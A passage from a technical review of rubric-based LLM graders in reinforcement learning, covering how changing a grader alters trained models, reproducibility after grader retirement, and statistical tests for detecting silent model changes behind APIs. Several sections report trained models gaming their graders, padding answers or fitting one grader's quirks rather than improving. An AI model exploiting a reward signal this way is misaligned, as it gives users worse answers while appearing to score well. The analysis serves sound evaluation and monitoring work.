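β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, the best possible model is π*.

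Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two replies, and the replies earn the same points on every criterion except one, which is worth 0.2. If β is 0.1 and the old grader passes only the first reply on that criterion, the optimal model writes the first reply exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4 times as often as the second, or 88% of the times that it writes either. If the new grader passes both, the optimal model writes them equally often. If the new grader passes only the second, the optimal model writes the second 7.4 times as often as the first.

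The formula also shows how training can magnify a rare error. Suppose 1% of the reference model's replies have a flaw that the new grader mistakenly rewards with an extra 0.2, and all other replies earn the same reward. The share of flawed replies rises to about 7% at β = 0.1 and about 36% at β = 0.05. Before training, a team comparing the two graders on the reference model's output might dismiss a disagreement on 1% of replies.

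These numbers illustrate a tendency and aren't a forecast for a real run. GRPO rescales the rewards in every group, so the raw reward gap of 0.2 loses its meaning, and developers stop training long before the optimum. Both Zhou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, at which the formula would give odds of exp(200) to 1 for the same two replies. In practice, the number and size of the training steps limit how far the model moves.

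A model in training can move a long way toward whatever the grader rewards. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical prompts with a standard rubric reward, which credits an answer for the criteria it meets and mostly ignores its other content. As graded by GPT-5.4, the share of the rubric that answers met rose from 22.6% to 35.7%. But the answers also became almost four times as long, and the share of their sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without the rubric, it chose the trained model's answer over the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

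No grader changed during that run, but the result still matters for anyone replacing a grader, because the model's outputs changed so much during training. Two graders may agree on the short answers an untrained model gives and disagree on the long, padded ones it produces later.

### Training one model with five graders

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader affects the trained model. Early in training, their method, RuscaRL, shows the model some of the rubric's criteria while it writes its answers, then gradually withdraws them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical data with each of five open-weight graders. GPT-4.1 then graded the trained models' answers on two medical benchmarks, one a set of 500 HealthBench conversations held out of training. They also compared each training grader's verdicts with those of human experts on 940 criteria, using Cohen's kappa,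 which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Grader during training | Kappa with experts | HealthBench score | LLMEval-Med score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

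Every grader produced a large improvement, including the untrained model grading its own successor. But two graders that agreed equally well with experts (kappa of 0.74) led to HealthBench scores of 48.9 and 56.6. Agreement with experts shows how often a grader errs, but not whether its errors fall on answers being compared within the same group or on flaws that training can make more common. Differences in where the errors fall may explain the gap, though the experiment doesn't test this.

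Switching to the smaller grader Qwen3-30B-A3B, which agreed with experts nearly as well as the original, lowered the model's score from 56.4 to 48.9. That is a loss of 7.5 of the 33 points the model had gained from training. Zhou and colleagues call the drop slight and report it while discussing speed, because the smaller grader cut grading time per training step from 60 seconds to 18. The score fell about as far, to 48.1, when they kept the original grader but deleted half of the criteria at random.

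The exact figures warrant caution. Zhou and colleagues don't report repeating the training for each grader, so part of the gap could be due to chance. The final scores also depend on how GPT-4.1 interprets the criteria, so a training grader that interprets them the same way has an advantage on both benchmarks.

To choose a training grader, Ryu and colleagues compared five candidates on 40 answers from the untrained model and picked the one whose judgments correlated best with the majority view of three frontier models. They chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had an average correlation of 0.714, compared with 0.644 for GPT-4.1 mini. This is a sensible way to reject a poor grader, but it may not show which of two close candidates will train the better model, as Zhou and colleagues' two graders with equal kappa suggest.

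Zhou and colleagues also reversed the sign of every criterion's points, so that the model lost points for good behavior, and trained with ordinary GRPO. The HealthBench score fell from 23.4 to 4.3, while accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell only from 61.8% to 61.2%. No plausible grader update would reverse every verdict, but the experiment suggests that a team checking its trained model only with exam questions could miss serious damage to the answers it writes for patients.

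### Gains that shrink under another grader

Training a model against one grader and testing it with another shows whether it has improved more generally or has mainly learned to satisfy the first grader. In a small experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow complex instructions, using rewards from Google's gemini-3-flash-preview. The 50 training steps cost about $12 in grading fees. On 81 validation prompts, the average rubric score rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from the original and trained models, the gain was 0.023 (p = 0.243).

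Rao and Callison-Burch rightly call this check inconclusive. The smaller gain is consistent with both no improvement and the full 0.039. The check used new answers as well as a new grader, so it can't separate their effects. They had also chosen the trained model because it scored best of ten saved versions on those same prompts, which tends to inflate the first figure. The gain would likely have shrunk somewhat even if Gemini had graded the new answers.

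They found a larger drop in an experiment that changed a model's instructions instead of its weights. A small Llama model reviewed ten scientific papers, starting with a vague one-line instruction. Gemini graded the reviews against a rubric, and a language model used Gemini's feedback to rewrite the instructions.

| Instructions for the reviewer | Score from Gemini-3-Flash | Score from GPT-5.4-mini |
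|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Rewritten from Gemini's feedback | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The rewriting improved the score by 0.38 with Gemini as the grader but by only 0.16 with GPT-5.4-mini. The rewritten instructions beat the expert's only on Gemini's scores. This would be expected if the rewriting had adapted to how Gemini grades as well as to the rubric. But ten papers, with fresh reviews for each grader, are too small a sample to establish which instructions were better.

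### When the same grader disagrees with itself

Some of a grader's inconsistency carries over into a training run even if nobody replaces the grader. Huang and colleagues measured how much this inconsistency affects the updates. They saved groups of eight answers from a GRPO run, had one grader score every group twice, and computed the update that each set of scores would produce. They counted a reversal when the two updates had a negative inner product, meaning that they pointed in broadly opposite directions.

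Huang and colleagues' method, SetGRPO, drops groups whose update seems too sensitive to grading noise. Reversals occurred in 3.5% of the groups it kept and 11.8% of those it dropped. It kept about 70% of groups, which implies a reversal rate of roughly 6% overall. However, the paper also reports a rate of 15.4% for a version that dropped groups at random, and the rate for a random selection should fall between the other two. The researchers may have measured this rate differently, but the discrepancy makes the 6% estimate uncertain.

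This kind of reversal rate serves as a rerun floor for training. To learn how a new grader version would affect its updates, a team could score saved groups twice with each version and check whether reversals are more common between versions than within one. Huang and colleagues found that similar changes in the advantages could alter the update a lot or only a little depending on which saved version of the model they used, because the directions g_i change as the model learns. A comparison on groups from early in a run may therefore not hold later in the run.

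Random noise and a change of grader version also have different cumulative effects over a run. Huang and colleagues trained on 64 groups at a time, so the other groups dilute a random reversal in one group, and the next random reversal may push the model the opposite way. A new grader version that consistently prefers one kind of answer pushes the model the same way every time such an answer appears. A version change could therefore affect the trained model more than noise does, even if it flips fewer verdicts than a rerun.

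The three sets of experiments compare unrelated graders or repeated runs of one grader. None trains the same model against two successive versions of a grader, so they can't show how much a typical update would alter a trained model. A direct test would train the same starting model on the same prompts several times with each version, then have a separate grader and human experts assess the results. Each version needs several runs because two runs with an unchanged grader will also produce different models.

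### Repeating a run after the grader is gone

A team that used a grader to filter training data can repeat the training without the grader if the team saved the outputs and their verdicts, since the verdicts show which outputs to keep. The same is true of preference data, which already records which of two answers the grader preferred.

Saved verdicts aren't enough to repeat a GRPO run, because GRPO trains a model on answers it has just written. Zhou and colleagues' main medical run used 4,500 prompts, with eight answers to each and five passes through the data, for a total of 180,000 answers. With an average of 11.5 criteria per rubric, the grader returned about two million verdicts. Those verdicts are easy to store, but they don't cover the new answers that a second run will write. The answers will differ immediately if the second run uses another random seed, and probably soon even with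 the same seed, since tiny numerical differences can change a sampled word and everything after it.

The team could replay the saved answers and rewards in their original order and get roughly the same model. That would check the original calculation, but it wouldn't show whether the method also works with another seed, other prompts or a larger model, which is usually what people want to know when they repeat an experiment.

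Several published procedures will soon be in this position because OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini in January 2027. Other graders used in recent work are also at risk.

| Work | Model | Role | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Supplied the training rewards | Retires in January 2027 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Graded HealthBench and LLMEval-Med | Retires in January 2027 |
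| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Graded two writing benchmarks | Already restricted on Amazon Bedrock in Sunkavalli's study |
| Evaluation of Google's AI Overviews | GPT-4.1 | Graded every criterion | Retires in January 2027 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | gemini-3-flash-preview | Supplied the training rewards | Preview model, so Google may give only two weeks' notice |

Others won't be able to repeat Gunjal and colleagues' training once its grader is retired. They can still repeat the training by Zhou and colleagues, who used Qwen3-32B, because anyone can keep that model's weights. But the published score of 56.4 came from GPT-4.1, so once that model is retired, nobody will be able to measure a newly trained model on the same scale. HealthBench's conversations and rubrics will still be available.

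Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics for their training data outside medicine. The finished rubrics can still be used, but anyone extending the data after January will need another model to write new ones. Both the criteria and the verdicts may then change.

### Resuming a run across a change

A run can also start with one grader and finish with another, though this is unlikely in a short run. At the speeds Zhou and colleagues report, their medical run would take about 11 hours. If a team rented a grader for that long from one of the companies that mainly host open-weight models, the chance of a change before the run finished would be about 1 in 700, based on the rate of suspected changes in Chauvin and colleagues' survey. But teams also pause runs because of hardware faults, or extend a finished run months later when they have new data. OpenAI's list of models gives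 shutdown dates for those it has scheduled to retire, and a training script can check these dates before starting or resuming a run.

Changing the grader between two steps can alter the speed of learning as well as its direction. Suppose 95% of the model's replies pass the doctor criterion, and for simplicity this is the whole reward. If the chance is the same for every reply, all eight in a group pass 66% of the time, so only about a third of groups provide a signal. Under a stricter grader that passes 80% of the same replies, 83% of groups would provide one. The model would start learning quickly again, from the borderline replies that the new grader fails. Switching from the stricter grader to the more lenient one would slow learning, and the team might conclude that the model had learned all it could.

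A falling reward curve can also come from either a model that has trained too long on the same prompts or a grader that has become stricter. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell during the last two. Nothing suggests that Google changed the grader during their run. But if it had made the grader stricter, later versions of the model would have scored lower even if their outputs were just as good, and a team choosing the best saved version by score would have picked one from before the change.

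A change of grader within a group, which a fallback model or a gateway can cause, is worse. Suppose eight equally good answers would each score 6 from the usual grader, but a fallback model grades four of them and gives 5.5. The mean is 5.75 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the four answers scored by the usual grader get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. Training then treats the difference between graders as a difference in quality, and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages however small the gap. If the fallback handles mostly long answers, the model being trained learns to write shorter ones. Regrading the whole group with one model avoids this but takes a few extra requests.

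### Comparing runs graded months apart

Scores on the same benchmark can quickly stop being comparable when the grader changes. Three papers from 2026 report HealthBench results for models trained on rubrics, but Zhou and colleagues graded with GPT-4.1, Ryu and colleagues with GPT-5.4, and Huang and colleagues with GPT-5.6-Luna.

The same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 23.4 in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 13.4 in Ryu and colleagues'. The two papers also differ in which conversations they use and how they compute the score, so the grader may account for only part of the ten-point gap. Still, copying a baseline from one paper to the other would be as misleading as it was with Perspective.

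Something similar may have happened in Huang and colleagues' main table, which compares their trained models with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Both OpenAI models have exactly the same scores as in Zhou and colleagues' paper on all eight benchmarks that the two papers share. Four of those benchmarks rely on a language-model grader, and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 for them. Huang and colleagues say they used GPT-5.6-Luna throughout, but different graders would be very unlikely to produce scores identical to the decimal, so Huang and colleagues probably copied the older figures. If so, their best model's apparent lead over o3 on HealthBench, 73.9 to 59.8, comes from comparing scores given by two different graders. Comparisons among the models they trained themselves don't have this problem.

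Regrading all the saved answers with a current model, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommended for toxicity scores, puts old and new results on a common scale, but each model still reflects the grader used to train it. If a 2027 method beats a 2026 method on that scale, the improvement may come from the method or from a better training grader. To separate the two, someone has to retrain the older method with the newer method's grader. Huang and colleagues did this when they compared SetGRPO with RuscaRL, training both on the same new base models with the same training budget. They could also use RuscaRL's original grader, Qwen3-32B, because it has open weights.

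## How to detect that a grader has changed

To detect a changed grader, a team has to check both whether the provider still serves the same model and whether the grader still gives the same verdicts, because either can change without the other. A superficial tokenizer change like the one at Chutes changes the served model but probably not the verdicts. Editing the grading prompt or the parser can change many verdicts while the model stays the same.

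The simplest check is to log the version name returned with each response, which would have exposed Google's redirection of its March preview. But a provider can change the weights, software or hardware without changing the name, so researchers have also developed tests based on the model's behavior.

### Testing the probabilities of one token

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few, usually between 5 and 20. A change to the model's weights shifts these log probabilities even if the model still picks the same token. They also fluctuate slightly between identical requests, because providers process requests in batches of varying size and on different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages:

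1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token with its log probabilities. Repeat this N times in each of two periods.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. For each token i, compute its average log probability in the first period, a_i, and in the second, b_i.
4. Average the absolute differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|.
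5. Pool all the responses, split them at random into two equal groups many times, and recompute S each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

If two tokens averaged −0.50 and −1.20 in the first period and −0.56 and −1.10 in the second, S would be (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. The random splits show whether ordinary fluctuation could produce a difference that large.

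To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They report the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one (guessing gives 0.5). With ten responses per period, the log-probability test reached 0.915. Comparing answers to 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and comparing 50-token replies reached 0.670. The log-probability test could usually detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. It was much weaker on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

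At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly request to one endpoint costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. That minimum would raise the annual cost to about $1.70.

Running the test every hour with a 5% significance threshold would produce more than 400 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues' survey of live endpoints instead compared adjacent windows of 24 hourly responses and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The survey would normally have missed a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

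The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned. The test also misses changes that appear only after the first token, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. A provider could in principle recognize the monitoring requests and keep answering them with the old model.

### Testing prompts with two tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the output tokens. At temperature 0, the least random setting, a model should always pick the most likely token, so most prompts give the same reply every time, before and after a small change to the model. The test therefore uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely reply. Tiny numerical fluctuations decide between the tied tokens,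 so the reply varies. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time.

The effect follows from the formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. If the scores of two tokens differ by d, the first has probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

at temperature T. A tie (d = 0) gives 50%. If an update raises d to 0.01, the probability becomes 50.25% at a temperature of 1, which would take a huge number of samples to notice, but 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. If d was already 1, the same update has no visible effect at low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test falls to zero for prompts with a single leading token. For border inputs it grows without limit under almost any direction of change. Exact ties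 ought to be vanishingly rare, but computers store the scores with limited precision, and rounding makes ties common enough to find.

To set up the test, the program sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps five that produced more than one distinct reply. It then samples each one 50 times as a reference. For every later check, the program takes three new samples per prompt. It then computes the total variation distance between the reference and new replies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies, and averages it over the five prompts.

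Three samples from one prompt are too few to show reliably that a tie has broken, because an unchanged model with an even tie gives three identical replies a quarter of the time. For a prompt that began with an even tie, the average distance is about 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if the model now always returns the same token. Averaging over five prompts makes these two cases easier to tell apart.

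On altered open-weight models, the test reached an AUC of 0.90 for about $2.20 a year, again with hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier method that used only output tokens reached 0.61 at that cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 inexpensive live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted only shifts that lasted at least four days and flagged eight endpoints. The change at one of them matches the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The changes at the other seven have no such direct confirmation.

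The test requires temperature 0 and a visible first token. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for extra reasoning tokens. Two endpoints were unusable because the API hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would also be unusable because users can't set their temperature.

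### Testing the text itself

If an API offers neither log probabilities nor control over temperature, a team can still compare the text that the model writes. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, do this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The team collects replies to the same prompts in two periods and measures one feature of each reply, such as its word count. Let F₁(w) and F₂(w) be the shares of replies with at most w words in the two periods. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

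D = max |F₁(w) − F₂(w)|

With n replies in each period, a value above about 1.36·√(2/n) is significant at the 5% level.

Dima and colleagues had five older OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They compared the text from successive models on perplexity, which measures how predictable text is to another language model. D ranged from 0.18 to 0.52. By the formula, a gap of 0.18 becomes significant with a little over 100 replies per period, so a few hundred would reliably reveal a complete replacement of that kind.

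Partial replacements are harder to detect. If a provider sends a small share δ of requests to another model, the expected gap can't exceed δ. With 11,000 replies, the significance threshold is 0.018, so a 1% share is too small to detect. Dima and colleagues found that comparing word counts detected 3% changes in the mixture 97% of the time with 11,000 replies, and 2% changes 84% of the time with 22,000. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, well above these shares, but the faulty replies may have differed less from normal ones than one model's replies differ from another's.

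A team that stores its grader's written explanations already has text it can test for a change in the grader, provided both versions graded the same outputs. If the outputs differed, they could change the length of the explanations even if the grader had stayed the same.

| Test | Access needed | Effort per endpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities of the first token | One request an hour, $0.14 a year | Most endpoints don't return them |
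| Border inputs | Temperature 0 and a visible first token | 15 requests an hour, about $2.20 a year | Hidden reasoning and fixed sampling settings block it |
| Text features | Generated text only | Hundreds to thousands of replies per check | Insensitive to small or partial changes |

These tests can run often and show when to look more closely, but a team has to regrade outputs to measure verdicts.

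### Comparing verdicts on the same outputs

The usual method is to keep an anchor set, regrade it with the same criterion, prompt and parser, and compare the new verdicts with the stored ones. The comparison should include a count of flips in each direction, because McNemar's test detects only a net change. In the doctor example, its statistic is 100/170 = 0.59, far from significant, although 17% of the verdicts changed.

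The turnover itself has to exceed the rerun floor. If grading 1,000 replies twice with the old version had produced 50 flips, the floor would be 5%. A chi-squared test comparing the 17% turnover with that floor gives a statistic of about 74, against a threshold of 3.84, so noise could not plausibly explain the difference.

McNemar's test is still useful for small shifts that all go the same way. The second row of the table gives the expected results of such a shift for 1,000 replies.

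| Change | Pass → fail | Fail → pass | McNemar's statistic | Turnover | Rerun floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor example | 90 | 80 | 0.59 | 17% | 5% (assumed) |
| Every chance of passing rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 300 | 20 | 50% | 49% |

McNemar's test detects the second change easily, while turnover barely rises above the floor. A team that runs both tests covers both cases.

The team should measure how much scores and verdicts vary when the same grader regrades the same outputs. It should do this before the grader changes, since the old version may no longer be available after a silent update. The variation depends on the settings. Sunkavalli found that using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated essay scores, depending on the model, but moved the average score by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading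 a fixed set of outputs at temperature 0, where the API allows it, therefore makes a change in average severity easier to see. To learn how many verdicts will flip in production, though, the team has to use its production settings.

### How many outputs to regrade

For a floor p₁ and a turnover p₂, with p the average of the two, the number of outputs needed in each comparison is

n = [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

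This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. It assumes independent samples, meaning the team measures the floor on one set of outputs and the turnover between versions on another.

| Rerun floor | Turnover between versions | Outputs per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | about 105 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |
| 14% | 19% | about 865 |

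Telling 10% turnover from a 5% floor therefore takes about 870 outputs in all, each graded twice. The last row shows that detecting the same five-point difference takes about twice as many outputs when the grader is noisy. A team can also use one set of outputs for both comparisons, grading each output twice with the old version and once with the new. This usually requires fewer outputs, because borderline ones tend to flip in both comparisons, but the calculation must account for the overlap.

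By this formula, Zhang and Yang's comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is too small. A rerun changed 12 of the 66 selected proposals and switching versions changed 18, a difference that would take roughly 330 selected proposals to detect reliably. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that switching versions disrupted the selection more than a rerun did, although average scores clearly shifted.

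A grader may have changed even if no anchor verdicts flip. If none of 200 flip, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%. In a training run with two million verdicts, like the one by Zhou and colleagues, that would still allow up to 30,000 flips.

If the grader gives numerical scores, the team can detect a general change in severity with a smaller sample, because it can compare each output's old and new scores directly. To detect an average shift d with 80% power, it needs about (2.8·s/d)² outputs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between old and new scores. Sunkavalli simulated this check on his five version changes. Regrading 20 essays detected each of four changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000 between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

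He also tried monitoring agreement with human scores. With 20 essays, this detected the largest shift, 133 points, only 77% of the time. A fall in agreement also doesn't show whether the grader has become harsher or more lenient. But comparing scores directly misses shifts that cancel out, so the team still needs to count flips.

### Did the product change, or the grader?

Many teams grade a product's outputs continuously and investigate when the scores fall. The product may have become worse, or the grader may have become stricter. Li proposes telling these apart with an anchor set of outputs that people have already scored. In his main setup, the set holds 200 outputs, and after every fifth item from the product the grader regrades one randomly chosen anchor. Because a change in the product can't affect the anchors, the grader or its prompt must have changed if their scores move by more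 than noise.

Li accumulates the evidence with a betting process. Let y be the grader's current score for an anchor and h the human score, both between 0 and 1. The gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

g = (y − h + 1)/2

and q is the average gap of the original grader over all the anchors. The process starts with a stake of 1. To bet that the grader has become stricter, it multiplies the stake after each regraded anchor by

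1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen only from earlier results. A second bet with the opposite sign covers leniency. If the grader hasn't changed, g averages q, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. By a result called Ville's inequality, a stake in fair bets has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value, however often anyone looks. With five criteria and two directions there are ten bets, and Li sets the alarm at 100, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

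If λ is 1 and the grader's scores fall by 0.15, g falls by 0.075. Without noise, the stake then grows by 7.5% with each anchor and passes 100 after 64 anchors, or 320 product outputs. In one of Li's experiments, a stricter prompt lowered helpfulness scores by 0.15, and the median delay before the alarm was 370 outputs.

He compares the betting process with what he describes as the industry's default, a z-test on a rolling window of recent results, repeated after every new observation. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 27 independent tests would give at least one false alarm 75% of the time. On streams where nothing changed, the rolling z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. The betting process raised one in 3% of runs on both.

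A second betting process watches the product's own scores for a fall. The rule for combining the alarms uses a guard window of W outputs:

- If neither process raises an alarm, report no change.
- If the anchor alarm comes first, or no more than W outputs after the product alarm, attribute the change to the grader.
- If the product alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within W outputs, attribute the change to the product.

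When the product and the grader have both changed, the rule names the grader, because a changed grader makes the product alarm unreliable.

Li tested the method on streams he built from two existing datasets, HelpSteer2 (replies from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries). Each stream had 1,200 items, and he inserted a change after the first 300. For the version change, he replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table's results for the stricter prompt use a guard window of 300, and the product also became worse in half of those runs.

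| Change to the grader | Dataset | Attributed to grader | Attributed to product | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | HelpSteer2 | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0 |
| New version | TL;DR | 50 of 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | 110 of 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows a perfect score, but Li's comparison of methods lists a 97% detection rate for the same setup, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. This setup was also unlikely to produce a false attribution to the product, because the new grader version was more lenient and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is the harder test of attribution. With a guard window of 50 instead of 300, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2.

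The number of anchors also matters. With only 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 outputs, the method detected the new version in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The larger setup's 240 regradings per stream cost about $0.37 at the prices Li gives, but its 200 human-scored anchors are likely to cost far more.

Constructed streams have a known change point, but they are simpler than live traffic, where topics shift and several things can change at once. The results show that the method can work under controlled conditions, but its delays and error rates are likely to be different on a team's own product.

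Because the process tracks the average gap, it also misses flips that cancel out. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet about 30% of the items received a different score. Li doesn't report how often scores change when the same grader is rerun, so an unknown share of those differences is noise.

The same betting idea could be applied to flips. Suppose 5% of verdicts are known to flip even when the grader hasn't changed. The stake could be multiplied by 3.4 whenever an anchor's verdict differs from the stored one and by 0.874 whenever it matches. This bet is fair if the grader hasn't changed, because 0.05 × 3.4 + 0.95 × 0.874 = 1. If the flip rate rises to 17%, the stake would pass 20, which corresponds to a 5% false-alarm limit, after about 31 anchors on average. Li didn't test this version, and it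 would depend on an accurate estimate of the 5% floor.

### What an anchor set can miss

An anchor set can detect changes only on the kinds of output it contains. Suppose 4% of a health assistant's conversations concern children, and a new grader reverses half of the verdicts on them. An anchor set with the same mix would show only about two percentage points of extra turnover, and it takes thousands of outputs to distinguish that from a 5% floor. Li's anchor process pools all topics, which he acknowledges makes it worse at detecting a change confined to one topic. A separate anchor set for each important topic would help, but each needs enough outputs of its own, and running more tests produces more false alarms unless the team sets a stricter threshold for each test.

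Anchors can also be too far from the pass mark. Excellent and terrible outputs rarely flip, so a set of mostly clear cases will look stable even if the grader now scores borderline ones differently. Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors understated the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and sampling error alone probably doesn't explain this, because six flips among 48 anchors are compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 25%, while the rate in the wider pool was 33%. Zhang and Yang suggest a minimum of about 24 varied anchors for a grader that otherwise works well, and a larger check if the result is close to a decision threshold. That minimum is meant for classifying large changes in scoring and is far too small to estimate turnover.

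Another weakness of public anchors is that a newer model may have seen them in training. Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of Zhang and Yang's proposals and Qwen 3.5 could identify 12%, and the gap between the two versions' scores was larger on proposals that a model recognized. A recent sample of the team's own outputs avoids most of this problem and, unlike a fixed set, reflects changes in what users ask. But the team has to grade the sample with the old version while that version is still available.

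Human labels can be unreliable too. The Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's study each came with one set of scores and no record of who gave them, so he treats the scores as a reference point rather than the truth. Disputed labels don't make a change much harder to detect, because a wrong label stays the same before and after an update and largely cancels out of the comparison. A team that only wants to know whether its grader has changed doesn't need human labels, since it can compare the new verdicts with the old grader's stored ones. To find out which version applies the criterion better, the team needs labels that aren't in dispute.

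## What pinning a grader fixes and what it leaves open

An anchor set can show that a grader has changed, but finding out how the old grader would judge a new output requires running the old grader. Pinning is meant to keep that grader available. The table compares an alias, which pins nothing, with three levels of pinning.

| What the pipeline calls | What stays fixed | Who can still change it | How long it lasts |
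|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Only the name | The provider, by pointing the name at another model | Until the next suitable release |
| Snapshot | The weights, on the provider's word | The provider, by changing how it serves the model | Until retirement, usually one to two and a half years after release |
| Reserved capacity after retirement | The weights, under a contract | The provider, within the contract's terms | As long as the contract runs |
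| Open weights in the user's own copy, under a revision hash | The model's files | Only the user | As long as the user keeps the files and can run them |

Few teams can count on reserved capacity to keep a grader available. OpenAI offers it only "in some cases" and gives no price or duration. Microsoft's Azure customers can reserve capacity for a model, but this doesn't keep the model available past its retirement date, because Microsoft grants no exceptions.

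A revision hash is a string that a model repository computes from one version of its files. If anyone edits a file, the hash changes, so a team that records the hash can check that it is still running the same model. The hash should also cover the tokenizer and the template that formats each request, since both affect what the model reads. The team needs its own copy of the files because the owner of a public repository can delete the repository.

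### How providers name and upgrade versions

Providers promise different degrees of stability. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Google says only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change".

| Provider | A name that stays fixed | A name that can move | At retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | gpt-5 | Requests fail |
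| Anthropic | claude-opus-4-6 | claude-opus-4-5 | Requests fail |
| Google | gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-flash-latest | Requests typically fail |
| Microsoft Azure | A deployment set to one version | A deployment set to follow the default version | Standard deployments switch to another model unless the customer has opted out |
| Amazon Bedrock (Claude models) | anthropic.claude-opus-5 | – | Amazon sets its own dates |

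The form of a model name is a poor guide to whether it will later point to a different model. Anthropic's "claude-opus-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. But "claude-opus-4-6" has the same form and is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model IDs with that generation. Google's March 2025 preview had a date in its name but still came to point to a different model. The alias gemini-flash-latest changed as its name suggests, switching to gemini-3.5-flash on 19 May 2026, according to the copy of Google's changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026).

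Azure's defaults are risky for a grader. A customer creates a deployment, chooses a model version for it and then sends requests to the deployment's name. Microsoft's *Working with models* lists three upgrade settings:

- OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable moves the deployment within two weeks of Microsoft naming a new default version.
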